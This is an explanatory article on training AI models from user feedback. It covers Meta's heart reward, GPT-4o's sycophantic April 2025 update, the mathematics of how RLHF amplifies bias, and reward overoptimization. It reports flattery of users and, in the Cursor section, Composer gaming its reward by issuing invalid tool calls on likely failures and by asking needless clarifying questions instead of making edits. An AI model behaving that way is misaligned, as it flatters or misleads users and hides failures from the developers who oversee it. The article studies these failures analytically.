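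Missing hearts are also hard to interpret, because most people who like an answer don't react to it. Yet every message without a heart counts as a negative example in the training data. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues tried models of five user signals and kept the two most reliable, which predicted thumbs-up and continued conversations. They used these models only to help select training examples, and they consider using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

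Users rarely react to refusals with a heart, even when refusing is right, and the reward model built by Han and colleagues gave some valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward. Their reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone and style.

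Thumbs-up ratings have similar problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and flagged those that might distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up at above-average rates. These conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the conversations had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. A developer that trains on ratings faces the same ambiguity whenever its mix of users changes.

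### What Meta's chatbot learned

Han and colleagues trained all three versions from the same 70-billion-parameter model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and training moved it toward the highest-scoring one, with a penalty on KL divergence to limit drift. The team repeated this for roughly 10,000 steps of 128 examples each before the A/B test.

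| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, within the margin of error of what users actually did. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts reasonably well after the optimization, and the damage came from what hearts don't measure.

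Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because the zero point is arbitrary. They trained the helpfulness model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference d between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the reported scores are on that scale, the drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time. For the drop of 0.07, the figure would be just under 52%.

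The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Response length changed by 2% at most, so longer responses don't explain the increase in hearts. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when a user's message was unclear or gibberish.

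The extra goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. If they had earned hearts at twice the average rate, as goodbyes did in the training data, they would have raised the total by about 2%, compared with the actual increase of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. Goodbyes are easy to count, but other habits may have spread as much without anyone knowing what to search for. Han and colleagues say that reading samples and measuring sentiment can't reliably reveal subtler changes.

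Each reward model also had its own set of prompts, so when the chatbot answered a prompt from the hearts set with an unnecessary goodbye, the helpfulness model didn't score that response. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. That should still allow a goodbye when a conversation is ending.

### How training amplifies a bias in ratings

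Messages with "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart, yet training at the highest weight made them about four times as common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formal account of how this kind of amplification works. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the usual goal of training, which is to raise the average reward while paying a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best possible policy is

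π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, β sets how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its reward.

Now divide the possible responses into those that agree with a user's mistaken belief and those that correct it. If a share p agreed before training, the change in that share is

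p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of e^(β r) among agreeing responses and M₀ is the average among corrections. When β is small, this is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the difference in average reward. The factor p(1 − p) means that a model that almost never agrees with a mistake gives training little to amplify.

The reward difference comes from the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it equals the logarithm of the odds that they prefer one response to the other. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time, the difference is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers score the same and so do all corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β). For a model that starts out agreeing with 20% of mistaken users, the result is:

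| β | Share of responses that agree | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 23% | 0.003 nats |
| 5 | 41% | 0.11 nats |
| 10 | 65% | 0.48 nats |
| 20 | 93% | 1.27 nats |

The raters' preference for agreement is 55% in every row. Training can turn this slight preference into near-certain agreement because the policy moves toward the higher-scoring kind of response, however small the difference in score. A divergence of less than half a nat is enough to make a model that usually corrects people usually agree with them. In real training, the divergence is spread across many features, so this one wouldn't necessarily move as far.

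The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happened with "bye". If a goodbye doubles the odds of a heart, its reward is higher by log 2, and training with β = 2 would multiply the odds of a goodbye by four. Meta used a different procedure, repeatedly picking the best of four responses. One round of best-of-n can multiply a behavior's share by at most n, but further rounds can multiply it again.

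Knowing which answer raters usually prefer isn't always enough to predict how training will change a model. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is brilliant. Overall, they choose agreement 54% of the time. But the average log odds of choosing agreement are −0.09, so corrections earn a higher reward on average, and weak optimization makes the model more truthful. Strong optimization depends more on the highest-scoring responses, so a few exceptionally well-liked agreeing answers can make the model less truthful instead.

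To see how often rewards favor agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers increased optimization pressure on those prompts by using a larger n in best-of-n, agreement became more common. On the other prompts, where the reward favored correction, a larger n made the model more accurate.

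Shapira and colleagues' derivation assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data, so collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't remove the bias, but changing who rates might. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, while independent annotators are less likely to hold that belief. Thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot come almost entirely from people judging answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, these ratings should produce more sycophancy than annotators' ratings do, but Shapira and colleagues don't test it.

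The paper also derives a correction, a penalty on responses that agree with a mistaken user:

penalty = log(M₁ / M₀) / β, or zero if agreement isn't favored

In the example in the table, it comes to 0.20, exactly canceling the raters' preference. Of the policies that agree no more often than the original model, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But this approach requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a chatbot can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's. Developers can also remove some misleading correlations from the data before training. Nie and colleagues, for example, filtered out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so their preference model wouldn't learn to favor those features for their own sake.

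### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers built many candidates and picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a candidate known internally as HH, and those given it were more likely to come back daily.

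Experienced OpenAI staff also tested the model by talking to it. OpenAI later wrote that some of them said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account. Their sources said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on users' reactions.

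The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. People quickly complained that the model flattered them absurdly. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

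The A/B test was poor protection against this failure because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings. HH did better even on return visits, the Bing team's remedy for misleading metrics.

OpenAI was much more certain about what it had done than about why the model became sycophantic. It had added the thumbs reward, seen good results in automated tests and A/B tests, and launched the model despite testers' doubts. In what it called an "early assessment" of the cause, OpenAI said that each change had seemed beneficial alone, but it believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy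 worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account doesn't include an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct way to measure that reward's contribution.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

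Adding a reward can weaken the effect of an existing one without changing it. In an invented example, the primary reward gives a flattering response one point less than a plain one, while the thumbs reward gives it three points more. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the flattering response scores 0.4 points lower overall, and training makes flattery rarer. At a weight of 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes flattery more common. A moderate change in weights could therefore reverse the direction of training.

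The thumbs reward probably wasn't the only cause, because the problem had started earlier. Sam Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes an older use of feedback. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on such signals had barely improved on internal tests of science and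 reasoning. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare models side by side. One person described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

### OpenAI's use of user signals since then

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might correct for flattery that users soon tire of, but users can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that misleads them.

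OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported in its system card, which describes the model's safety testing, that it had made "significant advances" in minimizing sycophancy. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

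Altman went further in December, in a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google. According to the Journal, he called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example. He reportedly thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from them.

OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't influence future models too much. A spokeswoman said it balanced feedback against expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Neither statement specifies how much weight user feedback gets, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure it now exerts.

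OpenAI also uses more than ratings from conversations. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve the company's models.

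## Repeated retraining on interaction logs

A developer can also train the next version of a system without a reward model, directly on responses that users seemed to want, such as replies they answered instead of closing the window, or code they left in their files. Although nobody has to define a good response, the kinds that users keep more often will make up a larger share of the training data than of the model's output, and a model that learns to imitate the data will produce more of them. The next round of training then starts from that higher share.

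### The reweighting rule

Suppose a model gives response y with probability p(y), and users keep it with probability k(y). Among N responses, users will keep about N × p(y) × k(y) copies of y. Dividing by the total number of responses they keep gives the share of y in the training data, and a model that reproduces the data exactly will have

new p(y) = p(y) × k(y) / average keep rate

In a comparison between two kinds of response, A and B, the average keep rate cancels:

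new odds of A against B = old odds × k(A) / k(B)

Each round multiplies a behavior's odds by its relative keep rate. Take a chatbot that uses a chatty style in 10% of its responses. Users keep 6% of the chatty responses and 5% of the rest. The odds of the style start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.2 per round:

| Rounds | Share of responses in the style | Overall keep rate | KL divergence from the start |
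|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.10% | 0 nats |
| 5 | 22% | 5.22% | 0.06 nats |
| 10 | 41% | 5.41% | 0.32 nats |
| 20 | 81% | 5.81% | 1.40 nats |

After twenty rounds, a style that users only slightly favored appears in four out of five responses. The overall keep rate has risen by less than a percentage point, so a team that watched only that number could easily miss how much the chatbot had changed.

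If the keep rates were 60% and 50%, the shares would be the same, because only the ratio between the rates matters. The reason people keep a response doesn't matter either, so the chatty style would spread just as fast whether it helped them, flattered them or hid mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

Strictly, the rule applies to each prompt separately. If people keep more answers to easy questions, and the chatbot is chatty mostly on easy questions, chatty responses will have a higher keep rate even if chattiness isn't why people kept them. A model that learned perfectly would go on answering each question as before, but a real one might generalize and become chattier everywhere.

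Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the rule, with image generators in mind, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Midjourney, for example, offers four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset collects the enlarged images, so later models can train on them. In the paper's model, a user picks each of K images with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is a reward that nobody writes down. When K is large, a round of retraining multiplies each image's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds, the factor is e^(tr), the same as training on an explicit reward with β = t. Each round adds one to β, even though it may look like a small update, so β can keep rising without anyone deciding how high it should go.

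The rule also determines when progress slows. In one round, the average keep rate rises by

variance of the keep rates / average keep rate

so selection works fastest when responses differ a lot in how well users like them, and stops when they are all equally liked. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model retrained only on selected outputs ends up producing nothing except its highest-reward outputs. They demonstrated this with small pictures in ten categories, generating 50,000 images a round and keeping 2,500. When a classifier playing the part of the users favored airplanes, the model came to produce almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, the classifier favored any image it could label confidently. That reward didn't mention a category, yet the categories became more and more uneven, since some are easier to recognize than others.

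Mixing in data that users didn't select limits the drift. In the chatty example, the style would settle at about 12% of responses if half of each round's training data came from the original model, and at 51% if only a tenth did. In the picture experiment, using two-thirds real photographs kept the categories roughly even while the reward still rose. Such data protects less well against deliberate sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't stop malicious selections from misaligning an image model.

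### Learning from corrections

Users also rewrite responses, which gives a model examples it might never have produced itself. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) used these edits to train a code completion tool at Tencent. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever code is then between those two parts as the right answer. Another language model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion. Training reinforces the model's own output if the programmer accepted the suggestion, as in the reweighting rule, and teaches the model human code if the programmer replaced it. Retraining raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%, and performance was still improving as the team added data.

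Developers can use conversations in a similar way. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the user's next message, such as a complaint that it ignored an instruction, and works out how the model would have answered if it had seen that message first. Training then moves the model's original behavior toward this revised one. The method improved instruction-following on standard tests without a reward model or preference labels.

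### Meta's slow loop

Meta trained on its users' data less directly. For each new version of the AI characters, Nie and colleagues took recent prompts from user traffic, had a model write several replies to each, and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest if it cleared a threshold, a method called rejection sampling. Some replies came from models with 405 billion parameters, although the product ran one with 70 billion. The team trained on the selected replies together with examples from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model, which help anchor the result as real photographs did for the image generator. They then applied reinforcement learning.

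Users therefore supplied the prompts, while the main reward came from trained annotators, because the team could control the quality and mix of their comparisons. User signals also had biases that a model could exploit. People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings favors long answers over questions. The share of positive reactions also differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions from the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the response.

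The week-long A/B tests measured engagement breadth, the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters, and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among people who engage at all. Among the seven successful versions after launch, the best gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. New features account for some of these gains. Version 9 let users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 added images that the characters sent unprompted.

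Version 12 was the exception, as depth fell and breadth rose only 0.05%. The 70.7% win rate on user traffic had been one warning before the test. Another was that, on traffic from internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 above version 11 for only 43.7% of prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, which the team thought made the characters seem formulaic.

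Besides its 65% limit, Meta now aims for a win rate of around 60% and treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement grew again. But Meta based the limit on a single failure, and the team changed its annotation guidelines to reduce emojis at the same time, so it's hard to know how much the limit contributed.

Limiting the gain in each round also doesn't limit the total gain. If one reward model scored every version, and the scores followed the Bradley–Terry formula, eight successive win rates of 60% would give the last version a 96% win rate over the first, far outside the range that Meta considers safe for a single step. New data makes the later steps safer because it lets the team rebuild the reward model around the chatbot's current behavior.

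### Why the data has to be fresh

Meta's reward models went out of date within weeks. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotations up to September 2024, and it agreed with annotators on 61% of comparisons from the September batch of live chats. Its agreement fell to 50% to 51% on the October, November and December batches, no better than chance. A model trained on all the data through December scored 67% on the December batch. The annotation guidelines had changed little, so a likely reason for the drop is that people were chatting with newer versions of the chat model and comparing different kinds of replies.

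Prompts also become less useful for training as they get older. In another A/B test, the team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from chats with the latest version and the other on prompts from chats with earlier versions. The copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The difference in depth is almost as large as the one between version 14 and its predecessor.

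On-policy data is feedback on responses from the same version of the model that is now being trained. A common family of training methods, called policy gradients, depends on it. These methods estimate which change to the model would raise the average reward:

direction of change = average, over responses drawn from the current policy, of reward × gradient of log π(response)

The gradient of log π(response) is the adjustment to the model's parameters that makes that response more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes responses that did well more likely and those that did badly less likely. Once the developer has updated the model, the logged responses come from the old policy, so the average is no longer correct. Developers can compensate by reweighting the logged responses, but this becomes unreliable as the versions differ more, and it can't provide feedback on behavior that the old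 version never showed.

Even fresh logs can pass habits from one model version to the next. Nie and colleagues tried to stop training from adding emojis by removing them from everything the reward model read. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Each prompt contained the conversation so far, including emojis from earlier replies, and language models tend to imitate the style of earlier text. The team now cleans up the prompts as well.

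### Cursor's fast loop

Cursor first used rapid retraining on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

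which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to stay silent when a suggestion will probably annoy the user. The actual reward is more complicated, but it follows the same idea. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two gives only about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same number of requests, so most of the gain came from showing fewer bad ones.

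Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. In each cycle, software turns users' behavior into rewards, training adjusts the model, and the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) goes through automated tests before release. The five-hour cycle keeps the data on-policy or close to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that with older data, training would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

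In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest compared with those of Meta's best versions, but a loop that runs several times a day can accumulate many small gains. Cursor doesn't give margins of error or the number of checkpoints behind the result.

Composer also found two ways to game the reward. One used tool calls, the structured requests it issues to have other software read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail. If success were worth 1 point and failure −1, for example, an invalid call would be the better choice on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed the problem by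 counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage excessive questions. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and would have fallen steeply without intervention. Tab can similarly avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns zero, but its designers wanted it to hold back and chose the 25% threshold deliberately.

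### Whether users expose the gaming

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to game its reward than a simulation does, but they argue that it also makes gaming harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt helps reveal a flaw in the system.

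Users would notice many of the broken tool calls, because the task would stall or fail, but the model couldn't learn from their annoyance while Cursor was discarding those examples. The company hasn't explained how it discovered that problem. It said it caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, which makes sense, because a single unnecessary question can look reasonable. Only someone with figures for all users could tell that Composer was asking more and editing less. Any irritated replies from users weren't enough to reverse the incentive.

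Users expose failures that interrupt their work more reliably than failures they don't know about. If Composer wrote code that ran correctly but contained a security hole, the edit would stay in the project and the user would move on satisfied. This would count as a success by every signal Cursor has described. Jackson and colleagues write that optimizing a reward that truly captures what users want must lead to a better model, but the reward doesn't capture what users want when they miss a security hole.

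A fast loop helps with repairs because a corrected reward can take effect the same day, but it also leaves less time to notice a flaw. At a factor of 1.2 per round, the twenty rounds that raised the chatty style from 10% to 81% would take a little over four days at Cursor's pace and nearly two years at Meta's. A five-hour update probably changes a model much less than one of Meta's versions does, so the real difference should be smaller.

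### How traffic limits the number of rounds

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next one. At that pace, Cursor could run roughly 4,400 to 5,800 rounds a year, with 25 to 33 million requests arriving during each. A product with 1% of the traffic would need about a week to collect as many requests, which would limit it to around 50 rounds a year. Releasing a Composer checkpoint every five hours would allow about 1,750 rounds a year.

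The smaller product could run more rounds by using less data in each. Suppose its users keep 100,000 responses a year. If the developer of the chatty chatbot used them all in one round, the style's share of responses would rise from 10% to 11.8%. Ten rounds of 10,000 would raise it to 41%. The first of these rounds would still be fairly precise, with an expected change of 1.8 percentage points and a typical random error of 0.3. Splitting the same feedback into more rounds increases the optimization pressure, as long as each round has enough data.

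When each round keeps too few responses, chance can outweigh users' preferences. With only 20 kept per round, about two in the first round would be in the chatty style. Even though users prefer that style, it would have roughly an even chance of eventually dying out. This assumes that the model copies its training data exactly, and a real model wouldn't forget a style so completely. A large audience lets a developer run many rounds and still have users' preferences, rather than luck, determine which behavior spreads.

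More users wouldn't have let Meta retrain much more often. It deployed roughly 11 versions a year, and each one required annotation, training, safety checks and a week-long test. The tests alone would limit a team that ran them one after another to 52 rounds a year, regardless of traffic.

Most of Composer's interactions are short enough for users to react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that as coding agents take on longer tasks, people will check on them every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because users would be judging a finished piece of work.

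### Changes in who stays and gives feedback

The reweighting rule uses the same keep rates in every round, but these rates depend on who is using the product. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like the chatty style and keep 8% of chatty responses, while the other half dislike it and keep 4%. Both groups keep 5% of plain responses. Overall, users keep 6% of chatty responses and 5% of plain ones, as in the original example. Now suppose some users who dislike the style leave because of it, until those who like it make up three-quarters of the audience. The keep rate for chatty responses rises to 7% even though nobody's taste has changed, and the style's odds grow by a factor of 1.4 per round instead of 1.2. Over ten rounds, that multiplies the odds by 29 instead of 6.

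Metrics can improve even as users leave. Meta's engagement depth counts only people who use the characters. If half of a hundred users spend ten minutes a day and the other half spend two, the average is six minutes. If 25 of the light users then leave, the average rises 22% to 7.3 minutes, although total use has fallen. Engagement breadth would show the loss within a test because it includes everyone in the arm. But people who left because of an earlier version won't be in either arm of the next test, and they won't add anything to the logs.

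To correct some imbalances in its training data, Meta limits each character to 3% of the conversations, requires at least 10% of the samples to be the first turn of a conversation, and balances the data by language and region. These rules matter because seemingly neutral ways of selecting data can distort the mix. When Nie and colleagues tried selecting the prompts with the lowest average reward scores, role-play and romantic conversations turned up four times as often as they should have, because long conversations got lower scores. Although balancing can give a small group more weight, it can't recover the preferences of people who no longer use the product.

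The people who stay may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the mathematics by assuming that users' tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. If training uses only responses that users selected, a kind of response with a large enough early lead eventually replaces all the others, and users come to prefer it. Which kind wins depends on the starting point, but with enough outside data mixed in, the outcome is the same from any starting point. The drift is an assumption, though the paper cites experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions. If it happens with chatbots, a rising keep rate could come from the model adapting to its users or from users' tastes shifting toward its output.

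How much this matters probably depends on the product. Dong and colleagues trained their model on the work of developers at Tencent, and it also did better with outside users, so it had learned more than one company's habits. Code has to run, so programmers in different places have similar reasons to keep or reject it, while people looking for companionship or advice have less in common.

Logs can also shape a model for people who never used the original product. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*), and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together. Cursor says the training included trillions of tokens of its data on how users work with code and software tools, and it promotes the model for finance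 and legal work as well as programming. Programmers can often run code to see whether it works, but lawyers have no equally quick test for a contract, so a habit that did little harm in Cursor's logs could do more harm in legal work.

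## When errors in feedback are random

Even if every user rated honestly and knew what was good for them, a reward model trained on their ratings would make mistakes, because it learns from a limited number of examples. Some of these mistakes are due to chance. For example, if the few people who rated answers with numbered lists happened to be generous, the reward model will overrate numbered lists. Having more users helps, because chance errors average out as ratings accumulate. But some errors always remain, and training steers the chatbot toward answers that the reward model overrates.

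In an example from Gao and colleagues, a small reward model chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers it picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. From a hundred it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, and from 30,000 it picked one about a pothole. Having more candidates made it more likely that one would score far above its real quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the winner's curse, which also inflates the lead of the best version in an A/B test.

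### From lucky ratings to a habit

Suppose numbered lists make no difference to how much people like an answer, and m comparisons in the training data set an answer with a list against one without. The reward model estimates how much lists change the log odds of winning. The correct value is zero, but the estimate will typically miss it by

2 / √m

When the reward advantage of lists is estimated from 25 comparisons, the typical error is 0.4. Training multiplies the odds of a behavior by e^(β × its reward advantage), so at β = 10 an error of 0.4 in favor of lists multiplies their odds by about 55. With 2,500 comparisons, the typical error is 0.04, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

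The error could equally have gone against lists, but a reward model responds to many features, and some of the errors will be large. A trained reward model also repeats the same error each time it scores a list, whereas the random error in a live test changes every week. Training for longer therefore strengthens the habit of writing lists.

A useless habit wastes optimization without making answers worse. True quality falls when the reward model badly overrates responses that are worse than ordinary ones, which can happen even when its average error is low. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem for best-of-n. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the original policy. If a bad response has a 1 in n chance of appearing, the reward model can overrate it by √n × ε and still have an average squared error of ε².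 The bad response has about a 63% chance of appearing among n draws, and if it does, best-of-n selects it for its inflated score.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable quality, and that this shortfall has two parts. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger draw is more likely to include an excellent response. The second grows roughly as √n × ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the second part is about 0.1 at n = 100 and about 1, the full range of rewards, at n = 10,000. Cutting ε to a tenth lets the developer draw a hundred times as many responses without increasing the second part.

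### The curves from 2022

To measure overoptimization, researchers have to know the true quality of thousands of responses, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and defined true quality as its score. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

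They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found two curves that fit well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the damage that builds up later (this β is unrelated to the training strength above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently and returns to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000.

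Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. They call the point where it turns from rising to falling the hacking threshold. A developer that can measure true quality at a few values of n can therefore search for the peak without worrying about a second one at a larger n.

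Larger reward models had a smaller β, in a smooth pattern that let Gao and colleagues predict the peak. They had less success with the amount of data. More comparisons helped, but α and β followed no clean law. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while 8,000 different comparisons did. If chance is the problem, this makes sense, because rereading the same sample repeats its luck. (The gold model's labels contained no random mistakes, but the sample of prompts and pairs was still a matter of chance.)

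Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, so they repeated their experiment with 25% of the labels reversed. They trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, got rid of overoptimization in best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Averaging the scores did not eliminate it when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to avoid overoptimization.

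Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning of error because models that start differently tend to make different mistakes. It can't reveal the mistakes they share, and five models trained on the same ratings will learn some of the same random errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several ways of gaming the reward that went undetected for this reason.

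### A law for data and divergence

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the law for data that had been missing. If a developer has M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the largest KL divergence it allows in training, then the achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

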